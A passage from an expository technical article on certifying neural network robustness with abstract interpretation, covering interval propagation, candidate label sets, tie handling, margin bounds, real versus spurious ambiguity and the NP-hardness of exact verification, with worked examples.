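# Ambiguous outputs and abstention in neural network robustness certification by abstract interpretation

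## Classifiers, perturbed inputs and abstract interpretation

Robustness certification means trying to prove, rather than test, that a neural network assigns the same label to every input close to a given one. In abstract interpretation, one way of doing this, a program called the verifier passes a whole region of inputs through the network in one run and computes a set containing every output the network can produce there. If every output in that set gives the same label, the proof is complete. If the set includes outputs with different labels, the result is ambiguous, because the network may really assign different labels within the region or the computed set may just be too large. One can then compute more precisely, accept a coarser answer, or have the system abstain by returning no label.

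### Scores and labels

A classifier here is a function N that maps one list of numbers to another. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, the input is 784 grey values (28 × 28 pixels) and the output is ten scores, often called logits, one per digit. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest score, written arg max N(x). This rule gives no single answer when the highest scores tie, and Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, assumes that there are no ties. Many networks end with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials so that the results can be read as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the answer.

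A neural network turns its input into an output through layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants (together, an affine function), then applies an activation function to each result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutional layers, which are popular for images, slide a small grid of weights across the picture. This also computes weighted sums, so a method that can handle the typical layer can handle convolutional layers too.

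### Small changes, different labels

A network with high accuracy can still change its answer after a slight change to the input. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) shows an attack that adds a small multiple of a specially computed noise vector to an image of a handwritten 0, which an undefended network then reads as a 9. Physical changes can also cause errors. Albarghouthi recounts that light vandalism to a stop sign can make a vehicle's vision system miss it.

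Proving anything about such changes requires first defining which changes count. The perturbation region of an input x₀ is the set of all inputs that an attacker or noise could produce from it. Usually it contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a radius ε. With two pixels this region is a square around x₀, and with 784 it is a box in 784 dimensions. Requiring the same label throughout the region only makes sense if the radius is small. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 would include the all-black and all-white images, which no network should have to classify as a 7. Gehr and colleagues mostly use a different region, meant to model lighting, in which each pixel that is already bright may get brighter, independently of the others.

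Local robustness is then the property that the network gives the same label everywhere in the region. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, a description of a verifier developed at the French research organisation CEA, write it as

arg max N(x′) = arg max N(x₀) for every x′ in the region.

Local robustness requires a network to assign the same class across a region, even if that class is wrong. A network that classifies an image of a 7 as a 1, and does the same for every other input in the region, is locally robust there. Proving correctness would require a formal definition of which images show a 7, or a pedestrian, and the lack of such a definition is the reason for training a network.

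### Why testing points cannot prove it

Testing can refute local robustness by finding one point in the region with a different label, but it cannot prove robustness because the region holds too many points to check. In a modest example from Gehr and colleagues, 84 bright pixels in an image of an 8 may each get brighter by up to 0.085. With 64-bit numbers, this gives more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images.

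Sampling does not close the gap because, as Pulina and Tacchella (2010) object in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, it can only give a probabilistic guarantee. Such a guarantee offers less protection against an attacker than it suggests, since an attacker searches for the rare bad point rather than picking points at random.

### From points to sets

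Abstract interpretation replaces the points with sets of points. A computer cannot store arbitrary infinite sets, so the verifier works only with shapes from one family, called an abstract domain. Boxes are the simplest family, with one interval for each coordinate; zonotopes and polyhedra are more flexible. An abstract element is the stored representation of a single shape. The set of points it represents is its concretization, written γ(a) for an element a. For example, the element "x₁ between 0 and 2, x₂ between 1 and 3" takes four numbers to store, and its concretization is a square with infinitely many points.

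Every operation f in the network now needs a counterpart f# that takes an abstract element and returns another one. This counterpart is sound if, for every abstract element a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)),

where f(γ(a)) means the set of all f(x) with x in γ(a). Pick any point in the first shape, apply the real operation to it, and the result must lie inside the second shape. The second shape may contain extra points that the operation never produces, but it may not miss any that it does. A set of this kind is an over-approximation.

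If each step is sound, the whole chain of steps is sound. If the shape after layer one contains every output layer one can produce, and the counterpart of layer two is sound for that shape, then the next shape contains every output the two layers can produce together. The designer of a verifier can therefore handle each type of layer separately and still get a guarantee for the whole network.

An example from Gehr and colleagues shows how a box can be used to prove a claim about a set of points, and how it can fail to prove a true one. Take the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them is the square just described, which contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. Apply the operation that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂), and ask whether the first coordinate of the result is always at least −2. It is for the four original points, which give −1, 1,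 −1 and 2. But the box also contains the corner (0, 3), which gives −3, so the box does not prove the claim even though it is true of the four points. If the lower bound over the box had been −2 or higher, the claim would have held for every point in the box, including the original four.

### Intervals through one layer

The arithmetic for boxes is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0, 1], and a neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and then applies a ReLU.

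The difference x₁ − x₂ is largest when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and smallest when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so it lies in [−1, 1]. The same method gives bounds for any weighted sum. The lower bound uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. Both bounds include any constant term.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so a verifier only needs to apply it to the two ends of the interval. This turns [−1, 1] into [max(0, −1), max(0, 1)] = [0, 1]. The verifier repeats these two steps layer after layer until it has an interval for every score. Lemesle and colleagues point out that this takes, on average, only about two operations for each one in an ordinary run of the network, because each number now has a lower and an upper bound.

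The interval in this example is exact, because the neuron can output every value in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic can lose precision when two intervals depend on the same input. Albarghouthi gives a contrived network that computes −x in one neuron and then adds x to it, so its output is always 0. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] and [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1]. Each step is exact, but the result is too wide because the intervals don't record that one number is the negative of the other.

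At the end, the verifier compares the score intervals. If the lower bound for one label lies above the upper bounds for all the others, the network chooses that label everywhere in the region and is therefore locally robust there. Overlapping intervals do not prove that the network changes its answer, because the overlap may come entirely from points that the network cannot produce.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

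A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust region robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct yes or no answer. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer, in which case PyRAT reports "unknown". Interval propagation on its own is sound but incomplete.

Completeness is impossible for computer programs in general because the questions are undecidable, as explained in *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview hosted by the École normale supérieure in Paris. Ordinary feedforward networks are easier because they contain no loops. For a network with ReLUs, a complete verifier can in principle check every combination of neurons that are on and off. But the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows extremely fast in the worst cases.

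Gehr and colleagues compared their incomplete verifier, AI2, with Reluplex, a complete one, allowing one hour for each region. On networks of up to 600 neurons, the two proved roughly the same properties. On a network with 1,200 neurons, AI2 in its more precise setting proved 57 of 60 regions robust, while Reluplex proved 3. On one with 1,800 neurons, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none. A complete verifier with a time limit is therefore incomplete in practice. However, Reluplex disproved robustness for some regions of the largest network and returned counterexamples, which a failed proof by over-approximation cannot do.

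In 2021, complete methods still scaled less well than abstraction-based ones. Albarghouthi estimated that complete methods could handle around a hundred thousand ReLUs, and abstraction-based methods up to a million neurons. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) still describes abstract interpretation as one of the most practical and scalable approaches to certification.

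The definitions above concern real numbers, but computers round, so a verifier that is sound in theory may be unsound in practice. Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network verified over the real numbers may not be robust when its bit-level behavior is taken into account. PyRAT has a mode that handles rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic by always rounding in the pessimistic direction, so that the computed interval still contains the true value. This mode does not run on graphics processors, and users can switch it off for speed. Programming errors can also break soundness. The results of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) include a benchmark named Soundnessbench, with instances for which a counterexample exists. A verifier that claims to have verified one of these instances is unsound.

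### Where the method came from

Abstract interpretation is much older than its use on neural networks. In 1974 Radhia Rezig, a computer scientist in Grenoble, showed her future husband Patrick Cousot some handwritten sketches in which she followed the range of a program's variables from one instruction to the next. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021) reproduce the notes in *History of Abstract Interpretation*. Such ranges help detect integer overflows before a program runs. In a loop, a range can keep growing forever, so Rezig let a growing bound jump straight to infinity. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, turned these ideas into a general theory that covered many program analyses which had seemed unrelated. A feedforward network has no loops, so analysing one doesn't require Rezig's technique for handling them.

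Pulina and Tacchella brought abstract interpretation to neural networks in 2010. Their network had three hidden neurons and no labels. It predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from six joint angles. They asked whether the prediction stays within given limits for every admissible input. The positions in the training data lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. Their verifier proved that the predictions stay within 0.575 metres of the centre and found a real violation of a 0.55-metre limit.

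The method covered the curve of the activation function with boxes of an adjustable width. If the verifier found a violation that the real network did not reproduce, it made the boxes narrower and tried again. Precision was expensive: on one check, boxes a hundred times narrower raised the solver's running time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey, calls this work the seminal contribution to the field. (Albarghouthi's textbook dates interval arithmetic for network verification to 2018, which overlooks it.)

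In 2018, AI2 extended verification by abstract interpretation to larger networks that label images. Gehr and colleagues rewrote fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers (which keep only the largest value in each small patch) as affine functions with conditions attached. This lets AI2 use any abstract domain that can push a shape through an affine function, cut a shape along a linear condition, and cover two shapes with one. To handle a ReLU, AI2 cuts the shape where the neuron's input crosses zero, flattens the negative part to zero, and covers both parts with a new shape. It was the first sound verifier to handle convolutional networks, with up to 53,000 neurons. It took at most a minute and a half per property on the MNIST convolutional network and at most an hour on a larger one for colour photographs.

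Because the abstract domain could be swapped, the same experiment could be run with different shapes. On the MNIST network with 1,800 neurons, the analysis proved 11 of the 60 regions robust with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. At least 32 regions were therefore robust even though the analysis with boxes did not prove it.

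## How an input region receives one label or several

Once the intervals have passed through the last layer, the verifier holds a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ for the score of every label i. It can then do more than check whether one label beats all the others: it can work out which labels the network might still choose. Label j rules out label i if

uᵢ < lⱼ,

because the highest score that the bounds allow for label i is then below the lowest score that they allow for label j. The labels that no other label rules out form the candidate set. If only one label is left, the verifier has proved the region robust. If several are left, the output is ambiguous.

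The candidate set contains every label whose upper bound is at least as high as the largest lower bound among all labels. The set can't be empty, because the label with the largest lower bound always meets this condition.

The set also includes every label that the network assigns somewhere in the region. Suppose the network assigns label i to some input x in the region. Label i's score at x is then at least as high as label j's, for every j. Since label i's score is at most uᵢ and label j's is at least lⱼ, uᵢ is at least lⱼ, so no label rules out label i.

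### Five intervals, two candidates

*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) analyzes a toy network with three inputs and five labels. The first two inputs range over [0, 1] throughout, while the third ranges over [0.8, 1] in the first calculation and [0, 1] in the second.

| Label | Score interval, third input in [0.8, 1] | Score interval, third input in [0, 1] |
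|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2.3, 7.4] | [0.8, 7.4] |
| 2 | [7.8, 14.7] | [3.5, 15.5] |
| 3 | [5.4, 6.62] | [3.4, 6.7] |
| 4 | [−11, −5.2] | [−11, −0.5] |
| 5 | [7.8, 17.4] | [3.2, 18.2] |

For the smaller region, labels 2 and 5 share the largest lower bound, 7.8. The upper bounds of labels 1, 3 and 4 are 7.4, 6.62 and −5.2, all below 7.8, so the candidate set is {2, 5}. Widening the range of the third input lowers the largest lower bound to 3.5. The upper bounds of labels 1 and 3 now reach that value, but label 4's does not, so the candidate set grows to {1, 2, 3, 5}.

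A label is ruled out when its upper bound is below another label's lower bound. Label 5 has the highest upper bound in both columns, but in the larger region its lower bound is only 3.2, while label 2's is 3.5. A label can therefore overlap with label 5's interval and still be ruled out. Marzari and colleagues give a variant in which label 1 has the interval [−3.6, 3.2] and the other four intervals stay the same. Label 1's interval meets label 5's at 3.2, but label 1 is ruled out because its upper bound is below label 2's lower bound.

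### Ties

In their text, Marzari and colleagues describe the same strict rule, which removes a label if its upper bound is less than another label's lower bound. Their algorithm, however, removes label i if uᵢ ≤ lⱼ for some other label j, so it also removes a label when the two bounds are equal.

This matters when two labels have exactly the same score. If there are only two labels and both have the interval [3, 3], each removes the other because 3 ≤ 3. This leaves the candidate set empty, although the network must return something. The paper's safety test checks whether all candidates belong to a set of acceptable labels, which is always true of an empty set. The algorithm as written would therefore report the network as safe even if both labels were unacceptable.

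An empty set requires some bad luck. At least two leading labels must have intervals that have shrunk to the same point, as can happen when the region is a single input. But equality can cause trouble without emptying the set. Take the intervals [2, 3] for label 1 and [3, 4] for label 2. The algorithm removes label 1, yet both scores might equal 3 at some input. The answer there depends on how the program breaks ties. If it returns the label with the smallest number, the answer is label 1, and the proof that the network always chooses label 2 is wrong. (Under Albarghouthi's assumption that there are no ties, the removal would be correct.)

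The simplest repair is to require the strict inequality. Ranzato and Zanella (2019) do this in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* for an older type of classifier. When there are more than two labels, a separate classifier for each pair of labels votes for one of the two, and the label with the most votes wins. Votes are whole numbers, so ties are a practical concern. In one example, the verifier bounds the votes of four labels by [4, 4], [0, 2], [4, 5] and [1, 3]. Label 1's upper bound equals label 3's lower bound, so the strict rule keeps both labels.

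Another repair builds the tie-breaking rule into the comparison. Programs commonly break ties by returning the label with the smallest number. Label j may then remove label i on equality, but only if j is smaller than i. If labels 1 and 2 both have scores fixed at 3, label 1 removes label 2 and stays, which matches what the program does. This is slightly more precise than the strict rule, but the proof now depends on how the program that runs the network breaks ties. Ranzato and Zanella avoid this dependence by treating the classifier as returning every label tied for the highest score.

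Definitions of robustness also differ in how they treat ties. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, require that no other label score higher than the correct one, so a tie counts as a success. Under a literal reading, a network that gives all labels the same score on every input is robust, whichever label is correct.

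### Comparing scores or bounding margins

Ties affect few regions. Bounding each score separately loses precision much more often. Suppose the first label's score is x + 0.5 and the second's is x, with x in [0, 1]. Their intervals, [0.5, 1.5] and [0, 1], overlap, so both labels stay in the candidate set. But the margin, the first score minus the second, is 0.5 for every x. The intervals overlap because the lowest value of x + 0.5, at x = 0, is less than the highest value of x, at x = 1, but no single input produces both values.

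Several labels can remain candidates even when the possible values of each score are known exactly. In an example from Ranzato and Zanella, the region contains only two inputs. The scores of three labels are 3, −1 and 2 at the first input and 1, −1 and 0.5 at the second, so label 1 scores highest at both. If the scores are considered separately, label 1's can be 1 or 3 and label 3's can be 0.5 or 2. Label 3 then remains a candidate because 2 is more than 1, although the only information lost is which scores occur together. (The paper names label 2 as the extra candidate, but its numbers give label 3.) Computing the margin of label 1 over label 3 at each input rules out label 3, since the margin is 1 at the first and 0.5 at the second.

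Current verifiers therefore usually work on margins. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reduce local robustness for a label k to the sign of one number,

min over x′ in the region, min over i ≠ k, of Nₖ(x′) − Nᵢ(x′),

where Nᵢ(x′) is the score of label i at x′. If this smallest margin is positive, label k wins everywhere. Incomplete verifiers compute a lower bound on each margin rather than its exact minimum. Exact bounds on the margins would be enough to decide robustness exactly, as *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) points out.

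The candidate set can also be defined using margins, so that label j rules out label i if the lower bound on Nⱼ − Nᵢ is above 0. This rule removes every label that the interval comparison removes, because lⱼ − uᵢ is itself a lower bound on the margin. Finding the full set takes more computation than certifying one label, however. With ten labels, the verifier needs lower bounds on nine margins to certify one label, but it may need both lower and upper bounds on the margin for each of the 45 pairs to find all the candidates.

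A verifier can compute the margins by adding a subtraction layer to the end of the network. For each label i other than k, this layer outputs label k's score minus label i's score. The layer is affine, so the verifier already has a rule for it. Adding the layer does not help by itself, though. If the verifier computes the intervals [0.5, 1.5] for label k's score and [0, 1] for label i's score and then subtracts, it gets [−0.5, 1.5], which is no better than comparing the intervals.

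The improvement comes from merging the subtraction with the network's own last affine layer before computing any bounds. Gowal and colleagues do this, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes the same step. Suppose the last layer receives two values h₁ and h₂, each in [0, 1], and computes the scores

3h₁ + h₂ + 1 and 2h₁ + h₂.

The two scores have overlapping intervals, [1, 5] and [0, 3], so comparing the intervals leaves both labels possible. Subtracting the scores' formulas first gives a margin of h₁ + 1, because the h₂ terms and most of the h₁ term cancel. This margin lies in [1, 2] and is therefore always positive, so the verifier can rule out the lower-scoring label using the same information about h₁ and h₂.

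Gowal and colleagues store an interval as a centre and a half-width r. Multiplying a value by a weight a multiplies its half-width by |a|. If the two scores give the same value the weights a and b, that value's half-width lowers the bound on the margin by (|a| + |b|)r in the separate comparison and by |a − b|r in the merged one. These amounts are equal when a and b have opposite signs or one of them is zero. When the weights have the same sign, merging raises the lower bound by the width of the interval, 2r, times the smaller of |a| and |b|. In the example, merging gains 2 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, which raises the lower bound from −2 to 1.

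Merging combines the margin with only the last layer. Suppose an earlier layer makes two copies of x, h₁ and h₂, and the last layer computes h₁ + 0.5 and h₂. The network still computes x + 0.5 and x, but the interval analysis treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. The merged margin h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 therefore gets the interval [−0.5, 1.5], and the output is ambiguous again.

Zonotopes preserve such links across layers. A zonotope stores each score as a centre plus multiples of noise terms, each of which ranges over [−1, 1], and different scores can share a noise term. Albarghouthi gives the example of the scores 2 + ε₁ and 4 + ε₁ + ε₂. As intervals they are [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels ε₁ and leaves a margin of 2 + ε₂, which lies in [1, 3], so the second score is always higher. For polyhedra, the verifier makes the same comparison by using a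 linear-programming solver to search the shape for a point where the other label's score is at least as high. If no such point exists, the verifier rules out the other label.

For Marzari and colleagues' smaller region, the intervals imply only that the score of label 5 minus the score of label 2 lies between −6.9 and 9.6. They don't determine whether a direct bound on this margin would rule out one of the two labels.

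### A set, a "don't know" or an "unknown"

Verifiers report an undecided comparison in different forms, and the most informative is the set of candidate labels. For classifiers with more than two labels, Ranzato and Zanella define this set as sound if it contains every label that the classifier gives in the region. A set containing all the labels then amounts to "don't know".

They also use a single "don't know" value, ⊤ ("top"). Their two-label classifier uses the sign of one score, and the verifier returns −1, +1 or ⊤. In their example, the classifier outputs +1 throughout a small square around the point (5, 1). Intervals only bound the score between about −9.23 and 12.74, so the verifier returns ⊤. A more precise domain, which tracks how the score depends on each input, bounds it between about 0.20 and 3.07, so the verifier returns +1. With two labels, ⊤ carries the same information as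 the set {−1, +1}, but with more labels it doesn't show which ones the verifier has ruled out.

The third form is the "unknown" result that a verification program can return. This result depends on the question asked about the network, so the same bounds can produce "unknown" for one question and a proof for another. The table shows this for the two regions in Marzari and colleagues' example, assuming the verifier has only the score intervals.

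| Output | Third input in [0.8, 1] | Third input in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | {2, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 5} |
| Single value | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| "Is the label always 5?" | unknown | unknown |
| "Is the label always 2, 3 or 5?" | proved | unknown |
| "Does the network avoid label 4?" | proved | proved |

An ambiguous output can thus be good enough if the question allows for it. Marzari and colleagues build on this by grouping labels into a hierarchy of acceptable answers. The candidate set provides enough information to fill in every other row of the table, but the value ⊤ does not, and neither does "unknown" unless we also know which question produced it.

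An answer of "unknown" also may not show why the verifier stopped. Some verifiers split an undecided region into smaller ones and analyze those, and incomplete verifiers commonly stop splitting at a fixed depth. The user then sees the same word whether the last bounds narrowly missed a proof or were far from one. The wording also varies. Slides about the verifier GPUPoly, titled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, give the two possible answers as "Robust" and "Possibly non-robust".

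Even the candidate set does not record how far the intervals overlap, so two labels whose intervals barely overlap look the same as two with identical intervals. It also does not record which inputs might receive which label, or whether the network assigns every candidate to at least one input in the region. In all these forms, only the verifier abstains. The network still returns one label for each input, whatever the verifier proves.

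### The threshold example

A network with a single input z and two labels is small enough to follow the whole procedure by hand. Let z range over [−1, 1], and let the scores be

N₁(z) = ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − 0.5)

N₂(z) = t,

where t is a constant. Changing t moves the threshold that label 1's score has to beat.

Interval propagation starts with the two ReLUs. For z in [−1, 1], ReLU(z) lies in [0, 1]. The shifted input z − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so ReLU(z − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5]. Multiplying by −2 turns this into [−1, 0], and adding [0, 1] gives

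N₁ in [−1, 1].

Label 2's score has the interval [t, t], a single point. The verifier rules out label 1 if t > 1 and label 2 if t < −1, so it certifies label 2 only if t > 1. For every t from −1 to 1, the candidate set is {1, 2}. If the comparison used ≤ instead of <, the verifier would also rule out label 1 at t = 1.

Merging the subtraction into the last layer does not help here, because label 2's score is constant and so no h₁ or h₂ terms cancel. With h₁ = ReLU(z) and h₂ = ReLU(z − 0.5), the margin of label 2 over label 1 is t − h₁ + 2h₂. Its smallest value for h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 0.5] is t − 1, which is positive only if t exceeds 1, the same condition as before. The interval for label 1 is still too wide because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ both depend on z. N₁ actually stays between 0 and 0.5.

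## Real ambiguity and ambiguity caused by loose bounds

In the threshold example, we can find the true range of label 1's score, N₁, by splitting the values of z into three pieces. When z ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0, so N₁ = 0. As z goes from 0 to 0.5, only the first ReLU is active, and N₁ = z rises to 0.5. As z goes from 0.5 to 1, both are active, and N₁ = z − 2(z − 0.5) = 1 − z falls back to 0. The true range is therefore [0, 0.5], a quarter as wide as the computed interval [−1, 1].

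The verifier returns {1, 2} at both t = 0.3 and t = 0.7. At t = 0.3, the ambiguity is real, because the network gives label 1 for z between 0.3 and 0.7 and label 2 for most other inputs in the region. The ambiguity at t = 0.7 is spurious. The network gives label 2 everywhere, because label 1 never scores more than 0.5, but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

| Value of t | Labels the network gives | Candidate set | Ambiguity |
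|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | 1 | {1} | none |
| −1 to 0 | 1 | {1, 2} | spurious |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 and 2 | {1, 2} | real |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | {1, 2} | spurious |
| above 1 | 2 | {2} | none |

(At exactly t = 0 and t = 0.5 the scores tie at some inputs, and the answer there depends on the tie-breaking rule.)

With more than two labels, a candidate set can be partly wrong. If the set is {2, 3, 5} and the network outputs only labels 2 and 5, the ambiguity between 2 and 5 is real, but label 3 is in the set only because the bounds are loose. Better bounds could remove label 3 but not 2 or 5.

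### Where the looseness comes from

Part of the looseness arises because interval propagation ignores relations between neurons. N₁ could reach its computed upper bound of 1 only if z were 1 in the first ReLU and at most 0.5 in the second.

This loss has a simple formula in a network without activation functions. Suppose an input with radius ε feeds d neurons through weights a₁, …, a_d, and these feed one output through weights b₁, …, b_d. The output's true half-width is |a₁b₁ + … + a_db_d| ε, because paths with opposite signs cancel. Interval propagation gives (|a₁b₁| + … + |a_db_d|) ε, which ignores this cancellation. With random weights, the first sum grows roughly like √d and the second like d. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* computes the ratio of the expected widths for such networks before training. With 500 neurons in the middle layer, the true range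 is about 5.6% as wide as the range from interval propagation.

Zonotopes and polyhedra keep many of these relations, but they lose precision at the ReLUs. Let l and u be the bounds on a ReLU's input. As *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) explains, a verifier can replace the ReLU with the identity function if l ≥ 0 and with zero if u ≤ 0. Such a ReLU is stable, and the replacement is exact. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier must either treat the two cases separately or cover them with one shape. (*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) calls these ReLUs "ambiguous", which has nothing directly to do with an ambiguous output.)

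The graph of an unstable ReLU bends at 0, so any convex shape that covers the graph must also cover points off it. The smallest such shape is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle includes the point (0, 0.5), although ReLU(0) is 0.

Both ReLUs in the threshold example are unstable. Suppose a verifier tracks how each depends on z but replaces each with its triangle. At z = 0.5, the first triangle allows values up to 0.75 and the second allows 0, which gives N₁ an upper bound of 0.75. Tracking the dependence on z lowers the bound from 1 to 0.75, and the triangles cause the remaining gap between 0.75 and 0.5.

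Errors also accumulate over layers. The second layer starts from a set that already contains impossible points and adds more. Wider bounds make more ReLU input ranges cross zero and enlarge the triangles of ReLUs that are already unstable. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* illustrates this with a small network whose two inputs range over [−1, 1]. The wrong label's score minus the correct one's is never above −0.3, so the network is robust, but interval propagation gives an upper bound of 0.6. In the random networks without activation functions, the ratio of true to computed width shrinks exponentially with depth.

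Finally, looseness tends to grow with the radius. At radius 0 every interval is a single point and the bounds are exact. In the threshold example, let z now range over a smaller region centred on 0.25:

| Radius | Range of z | True range of N₁ | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| 0.5 | [−0.25, 0.75] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.75] |
| 0.75 | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1] |

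With t = 0.6, the network gives label 2 at every radius, but interval propagation proves this only for radii below 0.35. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, explain that larger regions also increase the over-approximation error for changes such as brightness and hue in photographs. The verifier then needs more refinement steps, and once these begin, its running time grows roughly exponentially with the size of the region.

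A larger radius also makes real ambiguity more likely, because the region may reach inputs with another label. With t = 0.3 and the same centre, the region reaches such inputs at radius 0.05. An ambiguous output at a large radius is therefore weak evidence for either kind of ambiguity.

### Telling the two kinds apart

A counterexample, meaning an input in the region with a different label, proves that the ambiguity is real. It must be an actual input, but some verifiers return a point from their over-approximation that the network may never produce. With t = 0.7, for instance, the computed upper bound of 1 makes z = 1 a candidate counterexample, but the network's actual score for label 1 there is 0. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), therefore describes checking whether the real system reproduces the counterexample.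 If it doesn't, the verifier refines its model and tries again, as Pulina and Tacchella's did.

An attack searches for a counterexample, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists. When t = 0.49, label 1 wins only for z between 0.49 and 0.51, which is 1% of the region. A hundred random points would all miss this interval about 37% of the time. An attack that follows the slope of the score can do even worse, because N₁ is flat for all z below 0 and a search that starts there has no slope to follow.

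Zhang and Sun (2024) note in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that attacks can overestimate how often a classifier is robust, while verification can underestimate it. If an attack finds no counterexample for an input and the verifier finds no proof, the ambiguity may be real or caused by loose bounds.

A complete verifier can settle both cases, usually by splitting the region or the unstable ReLUs. Marzari and colleagues point out that this can take a great deal of computation for large networks.

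### How hard the exact answer is

The claim that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). The verification problem is to decide whether some input satisfies given linear conditions while its output satisfies others. In a search for a counterexample to robustness, the input conditions define the region and the output conditions require another label to win.

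Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that solves every such puzzle. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

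which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. The sum reaches n only if every clause holds, so a verifier that can decide whether the output reaches n can also solve the puzzle.

Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof must also exclude values between 0 and 1 that are not close to either. The 2017 version requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie in [0, ε] for a small ε, but this allows x = 0.5, where the sum is 0. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs this construction and another gap, the lack of a limit on how long the numbers in a counterexample can be. It also shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

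The result also covers local robustness. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, encodes 3-SAT in a network with one hidden layer and asks whether the network's output stays at or below a constant on a box. This is the same question as whether label 1's score can exceed label 2's fixed score in the threshold example, but with more inputs.

If no polynomial-time algorithm solves NP-complete problems, as most computer scientists assume, every sound polynomial-time verifier must produce some spurious ambiguity by failing to certify some robust regions. If such a verifier certified every robust region, a failure to certify would prove that a region is not robust. The verifier would then be complete and could solve 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, in polynomial time.

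This does not make any particular network hard to verify. The difficulty comes from the activation functions. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that without them the standard verification questions become linear programs, which are solvable in polynomial time. Fixing every unstable ReLU as on or off also reduces the questions to linear programs within the region. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that U unstable ReLUs have at most 2^U on/off combinations, so making ten of them stable divides this maximum by 1,024. The threshold example has four combinations, one of which is impossible.

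Networks with few inputs are also easier to verify exactly. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) covers networks with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer. Listing all the pieces on which such a network is linear takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) time, times a polynomial factor. This is manageable for a shallow network with two or three inputs, but not for the 784 inputs of an MNIST image. The paper also shows that, under a stronger assumption about how hard 3-SAT is, no method can do essentially better in the worst case.

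Verification can take far less work in practice than in the worst case. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, even though 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive states.

Assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems in polynomial time, Soltanalian shows that hard cases don't always depend on finely tuned weights. Some networks stay hard on average over the noise when random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to every weight. Soltanalian notes that this doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard.

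### When people disagree about the label

Real and spurious ambiguity both concern a network's behaviour. An image can also be ambiguous because people disagree about what it shows. A network can be robust around a blurred photograph that half of viewers call a cat and half a dog, and it can change its answer on a slightly altered copy of a photograph that everyone recognises.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measure this disagreement with the score

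1 − (share of people choosing the assigned label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

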